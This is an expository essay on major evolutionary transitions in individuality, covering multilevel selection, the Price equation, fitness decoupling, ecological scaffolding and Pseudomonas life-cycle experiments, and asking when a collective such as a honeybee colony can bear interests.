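# Major transitions in individuality and when a collective becomes the bearer of interests

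## What a major transition is, and three meanings of "interest"

A transition in individuality is an evolutionary change in which units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. One example is the honeybee colony, whose ancestors were solitary insects. *Methods to estimate breeding values in honey bees* describes a colony as one fertilised queen, around ten thousand workers and several hundred drones (males). The workers collect pollen and nectar, produce wax and nurse the queen, but they seldom have offspring. They can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males just as a queen's unfertilised eggs do. However, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes how workers prevent other workers from laying.

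Colonies reproduce by swarming. The queen lays eggs in special cells, where the larvae grow into new queens. Shortly before the new queens emerge, the old queen and about three-quarters of the workers leave to start a nest elsewhere, as *Cryptic "royal" subfamilies in honey bee (Apis mellifera) colonies* reports. A daughter queen takes over the old nest, so one colony becomes two. A human body also reproduces as a whole. Its liver cells divide, but their lines end when the body dies, while the body may have children. In such cases, the larger unit is a collective, and the smaller units that compose it are its members.

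Whether natural selection can act on colonies as well as on bees depends on what natural selection requires. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, and a population evolves as long as all three hold. Its members must differ from one another, those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and the offspring of members that reproduce more must also tend to reproduce more.

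The conditions do not refer to genes or organisms. Inheritance could be cultural, and resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection still occurs. Lewontin cites experiments in which RNA molecules evolved while being copied by an enzyme in a test tube. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled in 1.0 minutes. Colonies can also meet the conditions, since they vary, some leave more daughter colonies than others, and a daughter colony inherits genes from its parent. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a set of things that meets the conditions a Darwinian population, and each thing in it a Darwinian individual.

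Selection at one level can work against selection at another. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle in the cell fluid of the mould *Aspergillus* multiplies faster than the normal particle, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Selection within each mould therefore favours the mutant, while selection among moulds acts against it.

### The 1995 list and the dispute over it

Lewontin assumed that living things are nested, with genes inside cells, cells inside bodies and bodies inside groups. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 2022 article, the philosopher Samir Okasha points out that the earliest life had no such levels, so the levels themselves need an evolutionary explanation. The best-known attempt at one is a 1995 book of the same title by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. *Early evolution without a tree of life* reproduces the book's list of eight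 transitions. The right-hand column below adds whether each transition combined units that had reproduced on their own into a new whole.

| Before | After | New whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Replicating molecules in compartments | Yes |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA | DNA and protein | No |
| Prokaryotes (simple cells) | Eukaryotes (complex cells with a nucleus) | Yes |
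| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | Doubtful |
| Protists (single-celled eukaryotes) | Multicellular life | Yes |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies | Doubtful |

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry described what these events have in common in two ways. They spoke of changes in how living things store and transmit information. They also observed that, in many of the cases, units able to replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger whole. The two descriptions pick out different events. When DNA took over from RNA as the store of genetic information, inheritance changed, but no free-living things merged into a bigger one. Language gave humans a new way to pass on what they know, and for that reason it was on the list, yet as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent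 life* notes, its arrival did not integrate free-living people into a higher-level individual. (Whether human societies might become such individuals by some other route is a live question, and Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, introduce a whole journal issue about it.)

Critics complained that the list lacked unity. The biologist Matthew Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, agrees and compares the problem to the one astronomers faced over Pluto. A category is useful when its members are similar enough that what someone learns about one probably holds for the rest. Herron proposes counting as major transitions all and only the changes that produce a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning things that selection can act on as units. This definition excludes the genetic code and language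 but includes several neglected events, including the capture of the bacterium that became the chloroplast and the origin of colonial animals such as the Portuguese man o' war.

Herron also rejects importance as a criterion. Other writers had proposed adding the Cambrian explosion (the burst of animal diversity about 540 million years ago) and even the paired fins of fishes to the list of major transitions. But importance depends on consequences, which biologists measure in different ways, and nobody can yet judge the consequences of a transition still under way.

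Sex is harder to classify. Because two animals must cooperate to produce young, some biologists consider the mated pair the real evolutionary individual. Herron mostly rejects this idea because mates often differ over how frequently to mate and how much to invest in the young, and one usually survives the other's death, so their reproductive success is only partly linked. Okasha leaves sex off his list of transitions, along with the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, and language. He argues that the shorter list avoids the unclear notion of a "way" of transmitting information, offers the best hope that the remaining events are objectively similar, and suits the search for a general theory of transitions.

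Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, dropped sex as a separate transition but defended the double approach as "a feature rather than a bug". The argument is that new wholes often depend on new kinds of inheritance. For example, when a liver cell divides, its daughters have to remain liver cells even though they carry the same genes as skin cells. Without a way to pass on that state, a body could not maintain a division of labour among its cells.

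This is a good reason to study inheritance and individuality together, but a weaker reason to define them as one thing. Herron points out, and it seems right, that if the definition includes new inheritance, we cannot ask how often new individuals arise without it. The narrower definition also suits a question about interests, because a new kind of whole might add something to the world that could have an interest, whereas a new genetic code does not. It is also close to how the subject began. La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues (2025) note in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* that Maynard Smith's first paper on the topic, in 1988, dealt only with levels of complexity and not with information.

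Under the narrower definition, *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* lists four uncontroversial cases: the first protocell, the complex cell, multicellular life, and eusociality, the way of life of ants, honeybees and other insects with specialised reproductive members. Many other candidates are less clear, including lichens, corals with their resident algae, and aphids with the bacteria inside them. Herron accepts that individuality comes in degrees and that any sharp line will be arbitrary. Some in-between cases may be on their way to a full transition, and others may be stable as they are.

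### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

In *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, Queller calls a transition fraternal when the partners are close kin, like the cells of a body, and egalitarian when they are different kinds of organism, like the microbes that formed the complex cell. Queller first drew this distinction in a 1997 review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book.

In a fraternal transition, relatives of one kind unite, like the cells of an animal, which all descend from one fertilised egg. Because such cells start out alike, they have no complementary abilities to combine, and the first benefit comes from numbers, since a clump of cells may survive better simply because it is bigger. Specialisation comes later and often includes a reproductive division of labour, in which some members reproduce and the others only support them. The problem for a fraternal transition is to explain how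 the supporting role could evolve. Kinship explains much of this, because a helper that leaves no offspring can still pass on its genes through the relatives it helps.

Conflict can remain among relatives, as it does in honeybee colonies. Biologists measure relatedness by how likely two animals are to share a gene through common descent. By Queller's figures, a worker's relatedness is 1/2 to its own son and 1/4 to its brother, a son of the queen. Its relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8 if the queen mated with one male, but 1/8 if she mated with many, as honeybee queens do. It would therefore be best for a worker's genes if the worker laid the eggs itself, next best if the queen did, and worst if other workers did. Workers do eat eggs that other workers have laid, which fits this ordering. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* reports that relatedness may not be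 the whole cause, since a colony also runs more efficiently when its workers do not lay.

Egalitarian transitions unite unlike partners. The complex cell began when an archaeon joined with a bacterium. Archaea are simple cells that resemble bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. The bacterium's descendants are now mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The initial advantage of such a union is a division of labour, because each partner can do something the other cannot. But the partners are unrelated, so helping the other does nothing for copies of one's own genes, and neither partner gives up reproducing. The difficulty is keeping the two lines of descent multiplying in step, so that neither gains by outbreeding or abandoning the other. Queller names mutual dependence as the main control on conflict in these cases, while Szathmáry names fairness in reproduction.

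### What "the colony's interest" can mean

Biologists readily attribute interests to organisms. Herron writes that each member of a mated pair has a genetic interest in increasing the share of its own gene variants in future generations, and gives certain anglerfish as an example. The male, which may be half a million times smaller than the female, fuses with her permanently and shrinks to little more than a gonad. The female often takes several mates, though the male "would surely prefer an exclusive partnership". Here "prefer" is shorthand for the fact that a male would leave more offspring if no other male fertilised the eggs, and doesn't imply that he deliberates. The shorthand is harmless in biology, but it can mislead when we ask whether a colony or a company has interests that other people ought to respect.

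The word "interest" can mean at least three things when applied to a honeybee colony. The colony has an evolutionary interest in whatever would increase its reproductive success, such as sending out more swarms that survive. It may also have goals, if it takes in information as a unit and adjusts its behavior to reach some result. After leaving its old nest, a swarm gathers on a branch while the bees settle on a new site. *The prediction of swarming in honeybee colonies using vibrational spectra* describes this process as a debate, and it looks a good deal like an agent making a choice. Lastly, the colony might have a welfare interest, meaning that things can be good or bad for the colony itself. A hard winter kills bees and may end the colony, but neither counting swarms nor studying nest choice would settle whether that is bad for the colony, beyond what it does to the bees.

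Each of the three can occur without the other two. A virus has an evolutionary interest and, on the usual view, nothing more. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, class viruses among the things that evolve by natural selection although they lack a working physiology of their own. A mutation that helps a virus spread serves its reproductive success, but the virus pursues no aim, and few people would say that its life is going well. (Philosophers who think that a tree has a good of its own, even without feelings, may hesitate here.)

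A robot vacuum cleaner has goals but no other kind of interest. It maps a room, steers round a chair that someone has moved and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. But it has no offspring, and a dirty floor is bad for its owner, not for the machine.

An animal can have a welfare interest without the other two kinds, though the example is slightly contrived. Wilmsen and Kost use the mule to show that a living organism can be sterile and so form no line of descent. Suppose a mule lies on an operating table, paralysed by a drug but still conscious. It will never reproduce, and at that moment it can't pursue anything, but it is in pain and the pain is bad for it.

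In most familiar animals, the three kinds of interest go together. A healthy dog looks for food, enjoys eating it and is more likely to have puppies because it has eaten. The theory of transitions establishes only evolutionary interests for new individuals, and only for collectives that meet Lewontin's conditions, although cases like the dog's make it natural to expect goals and a welfare too. The central question about collectives as bearers of interests, whether bee colonies or human institutions, is how far goals and welfare accompany reproductive success.

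## How selection shifts from members to the group

In young groups of cells, Lewontin's three conditions may hold for both the cells and the groups. Selection at the two levels can then conflict, as it does in the mould whose fast-multiplying particle kills its host. To judge whether selection has shifted to the group, biologists need to compare the strength of selection at each level. Many use an equation that George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972.

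### The Price equation for groups

Suppose that some cells in a population cooperate, which means that they do something costly that helps everyone in their group. The others defect, so they receive the help and give none. (Both words come from game theory, and neither implies that a cell makes a choice.) Let *p* be the fraction of cooperators in a group and *W* the average number of offspring that its members leave. If all groups start at the same size, the fraction of cooperators in the whole population, *P*, changes in one generation by Δ*P*, where

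mean *W* × Δ*P* = Cov(*W*, *p*) + E(*W* × Δ*p*)

The covariance, Cov(*W*, *p*), is the between-group term. It is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The within-group term, E(*W* × Δ*p*), is the change in the fraction of cooperators inside each group, multiplied by that group's average output and averaged over all groups.

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing without biological details. Some critics consider it empty, like a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning football needs exactly that information. On this view, the equation defines selection, and predicting its effects requires more detailed models.

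In a simple example, one group of ten cells has 8 cooperators and another group of ten has 2. Each cell leaves 2 offspring plus twice the fraction of cooperators in its group, but helping reduces a cooperator's own offspring by 0.5.

| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of cooperators at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 3.1 | 1.9 | |
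| Offspring per defector | 3.6 | 2.4 | |
| Average offspring per cell | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Cooperators among all offspring | 24.8 of 32 | 3.8 of 23 | 28.6 of 55 |
| Fraction of cooperators afterwards | 0.775 | 0.165 | 0.52 |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows more. The equation separates these effects into a within-group term and a between-group term. The more cooperative group is 0.45 above the average in output and 0.3 above it in its share of cooperators, and the other group is below by the same amounts. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.3 gives a between-group term of 0.135. Adding the within-group term of -0.08 gives 0.055, and dividing by the mean fitness of 2.75 gives the overall rise of 0.02.

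The gain depends on the difference between the groups. If both had started with five cooperators, the between-group term would have been zero and the share of cooperators would have fallen from 0.50 to about 0.45. The gain also would not last if the two groups kept growing side by side, because the share of cooperators would keep falling in each until defectors took over both. Cooperation persists only if new groups that differ from one another keep forming.

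The between-group term can be positive even when living in groups has no effect on fitness. Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, gives the biologist George Williams's example of a herd in which some deer run faster than others. If the herd is divided at random, the groups that happen to contain more fast deer will survive better, although each deer would run just as fast alone. Shelton and Michod, in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, exclude such cases by using counterfactual fitness, the fitness an individual would have if it left its group. In the worked case, a cell that left would get no help, so a lone cooperator would have 1.5 offspring and a lone defector 2. Cooperating is beneficial only among other cooperators, so this is a real effect of the group.

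### What shrinks the within-group term

Starting every group from one cell is the surest way to shrink the within-group term. If half the founders were cooperators and half were defectors, half the groups would contain only cooperators and the rest only defectors. The proportion of cooperators within each group could not change, so the within-group term would be zero. The between-group term would rise to 0.375, and the overall proportion of cooperators would go from 0.50 to 0.64 in one generation. *Multicellularity in animals* explains that when a group's members carry identical genes, selection favours any trait that increases the group's reproduction, even if it makes most of the cells sterile.

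With several founders the effect is weaker, and relatedness measures how much of it remains. Relatedness here is the share of the population's variation that lies between groups. It is 0 when every group has the same mix and 1 when each group contains a single type. In the worked case it is 0.36, which is above the 0.25 needed for cooperators to gain, because the benefit of 2 multiplied by relatedness must exceed the cost of 0.5. This condition is Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection theory, which explains altruism by kinship. Since both the rule and the two group terms can be derived from Price's equation, Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process, and that biologists spent decades arguing "largely over nothing".

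Real bacteria can need far more relatedness than that. De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013), in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose colonies spread over soft surfaces when the cells secrete a lubricant. Cells that make none can still slide on what others produce. The researchers engineered a strain whose secretion they could increase by adding a sugar. At the best sugar concentration, a colony of secretors reached the edge of a 9-centimetre dish within a day, while a colony of non-secretors stayed less than 1 centimetre wide. In mixed colonies, the secretors' share fell at every starting ratio, but colonies with more secretors grew larger.

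The researchers put these measurements into the Price equation. In a population with equal numbers of both types, secretors gained only when relatedness exceeded 0.53. They could take over only above 0.84, partly because colonies gained little extra from having more than half their cells secrete. If chance alone sorted the cells, the higher figure would require colonies to start from an average of 0.65 cells. Strong benefits to the group were therefore not enough. The wild bacterium reduces the problem by delaying secretion until it has carbon to spare, so it loses less fitness by secreting.

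In experiments lasting many generations, low relatedness has let cheats spread. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans and colleagues, 2016) describes a fungus kept for 31 generations. Germinating spores of the ordinary strain fuse, which mixes unrelated nuclei in one colony, whereas spores of a mutant strain cannot. Fusion favoured cheats that reproduced at the expense of their partners. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* describes a similar result in social amoebas, which live as single cells but gather into a fruiting body to make spores. After evolving at low relatedness, many clones could no longer build this body by themselves. Of the few such clones tested, three-quarters could exploit their ancestors in mixtures.

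A one-cell start removes variation only at the beginning of a group's life, and mutation brings it back, since a cooperator may produce a defector whenever it divides. A reproductive division of labour limits the damage. If only a small set of cells, the germ line, can found new groups, a defector elsewhere in the body may multiply but leaves no descendants in the next generation. Germ cells can also divide less often and so collect fewer mutations.

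Michod models this shift with a gene that shortens the germ line's development from 40 units of time to 5. A cooperator mutates into a defector with probability 0.003 at each division, and defectors multiply 10 per cent faster. If cells divide once per unit of time, a line of cells has an 11 per cent chance of losing cooperation over 40 units, but only a 1.5 per cent chance over 5. The gene spreads because it tends to stay with the cooperative gene it protects. As it spreads, the level of cooperation rises from nearly zero to more than 0.90, and change within cooperative groups falls almost to zero. The heritability of group fitness, meaning how closely the success of daughter groups follows that of their parents, rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

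Members can also suppress defectors directly. In another version of Michod's model, cooperating cells devote time and energy to policing, which lowers the group's fitness somewhat but reduces what a defector gains. In the worked case, policing that cut the defectors' lead from 0.5 offspring to 0.1 would shrink the within-group term from -0.08 to -0.016. Honeybee workers have a comparable effect on their colony when they eat other workers' eggs.

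### Two ways to count a group's success

So far a group's fitness has meant the average output of its members. That measure doesn't require the offspring to stay together. All 55 cells in the worked case could drift away and join new groups at random, and neither of the old groups would have a daughter group. The biologists Damuth and Heisler distinguished two kinds of multilevel selection in 1988, and Okasha later used the distinction to analyse transitions. In MLS1, as *A coarse-graining account of individuality* puts it, a group's fitness is the number of members it produces, while in MLS2 it is the number of daughter groups.

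Counting a group's members can give a different measure of its success than counting its daughter groups. A honeybee colony that raised thousands of extra workers but never swarmed would score well if we counted bees but zero if we counted daughter colonies.

By definition, a transition in individuality produces a unit that reproduces as a whole, so it requires MLS2. Under MLS1, a group is an environment in which cells do better or worse. The cells may evolve to be very cooperative, but the groups do not yet form a Darwinian population, because no group has a parent group to resemble. For example, selection among groups can change the size at which they split only if groups that split at different sizes leave different numbers of daughters, and if daughters tend to split at the same size as their parents. The Price equation still applies, with *W* as the number of daughter groups and *p*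 as the splitting size. The covariance term then measures selection among groups, and the other term measures how far daughters differ from their parents.

Paul Rainey and other critics object that the theory describes the populations before and after this change without explaining how one becomes the other. They say it assumes that groups already leave offspring. Michod answers that groups of reproducing cells will differ in output from the start, and that genes for a germ line or for policing then make each group's offspring more like their parent. This explains how inheritance between groups improves, but it is less convincing about how groups first come to reproduce, because every generation in the model already begins with cells that come from adult groups and found new ones.

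### Fitness decoupling

In 2003, Michod and Nedelcu described the passage from MLS1 to MLS2 as a decoupling, in which a group's success stops depending directly on how well its cells would do. Michod also describes it as a transfer of fitness from cells to the group. For example, a germ cell survives poorly alone and a somatic cell, which only supports the others, cannot reproduce, but a group that contains both can do very well.

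Laboratory work seemed to confirm the claim. Hammerschmidt and colleagues reported in 2014 that groups of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* had evolved to persist better than their ancestors, while their cells had become less successful. But Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, including Hammerschmidt, argue in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022) that such a comparison between groups and cells is invalid. The experimenters had measured groups over a full group generation but cells over only part of one, because measuring cells over the full cycle was impractical. Measures of fitness are comparable only if they cover the same events. If one of two identical plants grows in richer soil, it will set more seed, but that doesn't make it fitter. In *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Bourrat had earlier raised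 the same objection to Okasha's account.

Bourrat and colleagues prove that comparable measures cannot decouple, on the main condition that the mix of group sizes becomes stable. They model a population of genetically uniform cells that live in groups of various sizes. At each step a group may grow, shrink, die or release single cells that found new groups. Once the mix of sizes is stable, the number of groups of each size multiplies by the same factor, λ, at every step. The average number of cells per group then stays constant, so the total number of cells also multiplies by λ. If groups average 100 cells, twice as many groups means twice as many cells. The long-run growth rate, ln λ, is therefore the same for cells as for groups. The proof fails only if groups can grow or shrink without limit, so that the mix of sizes never stabilizes.

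An apparent decoupling arises when researchers compare the growth of groups with some narrower measure of the growth of cells.

| Measure | What it counts | Relation to group fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Group fitness | Groups, over whole life cycles | |
| Full cell fitness | All cells, over whole life cycles | Always equal |
| Cell fitness within a group | Cells in one growing group, ignoring births and deaths of groups | Can move the other way |
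| Counterfactual cell fitness | Cells as they would multiply if groups could not form | Can move the other way |

Michod accepts the equality between cell fitness and group fitness, and in 2014 he and Shelton described the two as "mathematically equivalent ways of bookkeeping". In their later account, group fitness decouples from counterfactual fitness, which is the fitness a cell would have alone. In the worked case, when all-cooperator groups replace all-defector groups, the average output of a member rises from 2 to 3.5, while the output it would have alone falls from 2 to 1.5.

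Herron, who reviewed the article for the journal *eLife*, objected that an earlier draft attacked a version of the theory that Michod had disowned. In the published exchange with the reviewers, Bourrat and colleagues agree that counterfactual fitness is useful but still reject the word "transfer", because nothing can pass from a hypothetical quantity to a real one. Michod concedes that the word may wrongly suggest a fixed total of fitness that cells and groups divide between them. He still uses it loosely, because altruism lowers the cell's fitness and raises the group's.

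Bourrat and colleagues also deny that a fall in counterfactual fitness explains anything about how groups evolve. They discuss snowflake yeast, whose cells stay attached after dividing and form clusters. Round cells do best alone, but long cells pack better into a large cluster, so selection in clusters favours long cells. If long cells also did better alone, the clusters would evolve the same way, but the cells' counterfactual fitness would rise instead of fall.

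Bourrat and colleagues' arithmetic is right, but the equality they find between long-run growth rates concerns a uniform population, and their model leaves out cheats. A cancer cell can still outgrow its neighbours within a body, so equal long-run growth rates do not rule out conflict between a member and its group. A fall in counterfactual fitness shows that members have become dependent on the group and would now do badly alone, not that the group prospers at their expense.

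### Trade-offs between traits

Bourrat and colleagues propose studying traits instead of fitness, and in particular the trade-offs that prevent a cell from doing two things well at once. For example, many cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, also fix nitrogen, converting it from the air into ammonia, but the enzyme that does this is sensitive to the oxygen that photosynthesis releases. Some single-celled species therefore photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen at night. In *Anabaena*, which grows as a chain of cells, specialised cells fix nitrogen and exchange it for carbon products from their neighbours. The chain can therefore do both at once, which breaks a trade-off that still constrains single cells.

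In their model, most mutations trade a group's survival against its growth, but a few rare ones improve both. Newly formed groups first evolve quickly by giving up some growth for better survival. Counterfactual fitness falls during this phase, so researchers may report decoupling. Later the rare mutations accumulate and the groups escape the trade-off, after which counterfactual fitness need not fall further. Most of the evolved *Pseudomonas fluorescens* lines seemed to be in the earlier phase, since their groups persisted better but contained fewer cells. Two lines improved their persistence without losing cells because of a genetic switch between the stages of their life cycle.

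The reviewers replied that organisms break trade-offs all the time without becoming parts of a new individual. One of their examples was a zebra herd. If zebras take turns watching for lions, each can eat more without greater risk, but this brings the herd no closer to being an organism. Will Ratcliff, the editor who handled the article, added that a transition may advance without breaking any trade-off. In snowflake yeast, mutations that lengthen the cells make clusters larger and cell growth slower. Selection among clusters produced this change, which biologists could detect from a fall in counterfactual fitness but not by looking for broken trade-offs.

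Bourrat and colleagues concede in the published article that a broken trade-off does not by itself mark a transition. They suggest that a group system with no detectable broken trade-off is probably still at an early stage. That is a reasonable working rule, though the yeast shows that groups can adapt a good deal before they break a trade-off. In their reply to the reviewers, they add that a researcher would also need evidence that the groups are clearly separate or becoming so, which would exclude a herd whose members come and go.

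## How a group first comes to reproduce

Michod's models assume that groups can already reproduce. To do so, a group has to release cells that can survive alone and then grow into a group like the original. Biologists normally explain such a complex ability by natural selection, but selection among groups can act only if groups already leave offspring. As Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, this explanation would make group reproduction a cause of its own evolution.

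Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, credits the philosopher James Griesemer, along with Okasha, with recognizing that a theory of transitions must explain higher-level organisms without presupposing them. Such explanations can easily become circular. For example, starting each group from one or very few cells (a reproductive bottleneck) strengthens selection among groups, but a bottleneck is itself a complex trait that benefits the group, so it looks like a product of that same selection. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, find a similar circularity in explaining individuality and inheritance, since a single process produces them.

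Clarke thinks the circle is only apparent and comes from expecting the features of complex organisms at the start of a transition. Suppose a mutation makes a cell slightly sticky. Its daughters stay attached, and the clump grows until moving water tears it apart, and each piece then grows. Coral colonies multiply in much the same way when storms break them up. Cells in one clump share their surroundings, so they tend to do well or badly together, and some of the variation in success is now between clumps. If clumps also have an advantage, such as being too big for a predator to swallow, selection among them can begin, and bottlenecks and germ lines can evolve later.

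This answers the logical objection, because a chance mutation is not a product of selection among groups. It is less clear how far such clumps could evolve. Clarke accepts that pieces torn off at random inherit much less from the parent group than offspring produced by more orderly division. Sticking together can also be harmful. For example, sticky *Pseudomonas* cells do badly in shaken broth.

In snowflake yeast, existing genes seem to have made group reproduction more orderly. Will Ratcliff and colleagues, who described the yeast in 2012, evolved it by repeatedly keeping the cells that sank fastest, which favoured heavy clusters. The attached cells form branches, and a branch that breaks off becomes a new cluster. According to Rainey, genes that control cell death in single yeast cells are essential to breaking the branches. If so, the clusters reused an old mechanism instead of evolving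 one for reproduction, though Rainey doubts that every group had suitable genes to reuse. The branching shape also helps inheritance. All the cells in a broken-off branch descend from the one at its base, so the new cluster has in effect passed through a one-cell bottleneck.

### Ecological scaffolding

The environment is another possible starting point. In ecological scaffolding, outside conditions make groups vary, reproduce and resemble their parents before the groups can do so on their own. Rainey's example is a pond whose bacteria have used up most of the oxygen in the water. There is plenty at the surface, but cells can grow there only if they have something to hold on to, which reeds provide. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat.

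The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ from one another. Each mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks, which frees its reed. A cell from a surviving mat can then drift over, settle there and grow into a new mat. The surviving mat has in effect had a daughter, although its cells have not evolved any ability to make one. The daughter tends to resemble its parent because it grew from one of the parent's cells. If some kinds of mat last longer or spread to more reeds than others, all three of Lewontin's conditions hold for mats.

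Selection now works on two timescales. Within a mat, the cells that divide fastest become more common within hours. Over the longer period in which mats die and are replaced, a mat that falls apart early leaves few daughter mats. Cells that grow slowly because they use resources to make glue may therefore do better in the long run.

Clarke's account starts from a lucky mutation and Rainey's from a lucky environment. The two complement each other, since mats need both cells that stick and reeds to stick to. It is uncertain how often nature supplies the right environment, but Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, think the conditions are probably rare. Their most plausible natural case is a beetle or other insect that carries a community of mites, nematodes and microbes from one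 short-lived food source to the next. The conditions can also be artificial, and Rainey's article is mainly about whether law and custom could impose them on humans and their AI devices.

### Cheats as a germ line

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in glass vials of still broth, where the bacteria soon use up the oxygen. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders make a glue that holds their daughter cells together, forming a mat at the surface. Making glue uses resources, and smooth mutants soon arise that benefit from the mat without making glue. They multiply until the mat collapses.

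Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed in 2010 that cheats, which most theories of transitions treat as a danger that groups must suppress, might have been the first germ line. A mat cannot reproduce by itself, but a smooth cell can leave it, and if one of that cell's descendants mutates back to the wrinkly type, it can start another mat.

The experiment turned this idea into a life cycle with two phases. Each mat grew for six days from a single wrinkly type. The line survived only if the mat was then still intact and had produced smooth cells. The researchers moved these cells to a fresh vial, where they had three days to produce wrinkly ones. A colony of the most common wrinkly type then founded the next mat. At first, every change of phase required a new mutation. In a first trial, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced enough smooth cells in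 time.

In the main experiment, successful lines could also multiply. The researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population took its place, much as a mat in the pond spreads to an empty reed. Rarely, all eight failed, and a line from elsewhere in the experiment restarted the population. About five lines in each population failed every generation, so selection among lines was strong. The experiment ran for ten generations over 140 days and used 2,400 vials.

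At the end of the experiment, the evolved lines left more daughter mats than their ancestors, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). Their mats contained fewer cells, but Bourrat and colleagues deny that this is a decoupling of fitness. The change in the life cycle is easier to interpret, since smooth cells appeared earlier and more reliably in the first phase, as did wrinkly cells in the second.

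The fittest line had evolved a genetic switch. It carried a mutation in *mutS*, a gene that helps repair copying errors in DNA. Without normal repair, errors are common wherever the DNA letter G occurs many times in a row. A run of seven Gs lies in a gene that can turn on glue production. An extra G disables the gene and makes the cell smooth, and losing the extra G makes it wrinkly again. The switch arose in one line and spread to all eight lines of its population. When the researchers restored the normal *mutS* gene, the line changed phase more slowly and less reliably.

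A control experiment used the same replacement of failed lines and the same bottleneck, but wrinkly cells founded both phases, so no smooth cell was ever passed on. These lines also left more daughter mats than their ancestors, but faster cell growth could explain the whole improvement. They produced smooth cells later and less often than their ancestors, so selection had pushed the same trait in opposite directions, depending on whether mats reproduced through their cheats. This is good evidence that the evolved switching was an adaptation of the life cycle and not a side effect of better cell growth.

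In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025), Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues continued the winning line for ten more generations in two versions, one with its switch and one with *mutS* repaired. They used the original 17-millimetre-wide vials and new 35-millimetre ones, in which a mat is harder to hold together. In the first generation, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the wide vials, compared with 3 of 96 in the narrow ones.

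Lines without the switch almost died out in the wide vials. In the second generation, a mutation in another repair gene, *mutL*, restored rapid switching in one vial. Every line alive at the end descended from that vial, and without the mutation the lines would all have been extinct by the third generation. Reversing the mutation in one of the surviving lines removed most of the advantage. Reliable switching had therefore evolved twice, each time through damage to DNA repair.

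The lines that did best at first later got worse. Lines with the switch rarely failed in narrow vials, so there were few empty places for better lines to fill. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that selection within lines then became relatively stronger and weakened traits that helped the lines survive. If they are right, regular deaths of groups are an essential part of the scaffold, and groups that rarely die may lose the adaptations that made them durable.

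Neither experiment produced a group that reproduces entirely by its own means. The researchers still broke up the mats, spread the cells on plates, picked colonies by their appearance and moved them to new vials. The switch also works by mutation, whereas cells in developing animals and plants become different by turning genes on and off without changing their DNA. As a side effect, lines with the *mutL* mutation accumulated an average of 29 mutations per generation, compared with one in the lines that never regained a switch. Doulcier and colleagues think that true developmental control could hardly evolve under this procedure, because the two types of cell have to look different on a plate. They describe a revised version that tests only whether cells disperse. In work they had not yet published, it produced lines that change phase by developmental control.

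### Inheritance in mixed groups

A mat that grows from one cell inherits that cell's genes. Inheritance is harder to explain in egalitarian transitions, which join unlike partners. Even if both partners get into the daughter group, they may arrive in the wrong proportions, or one may outgrow the other.

Rainey reports an experiment on this problem with two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of each strain, a mixture that looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose the 30 communities closest to an even mix and discarded the rest. They moved two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community into two fresh wells, giving it two daughter communities. In a control, they chose the 30 communities at random.

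After 35 cycles, green cells had taken over every control community because they grew slightly faster. Yellow communities survived where the experimenters had selected for colour, so selection among communities was strong enough to counteract selection among cells.

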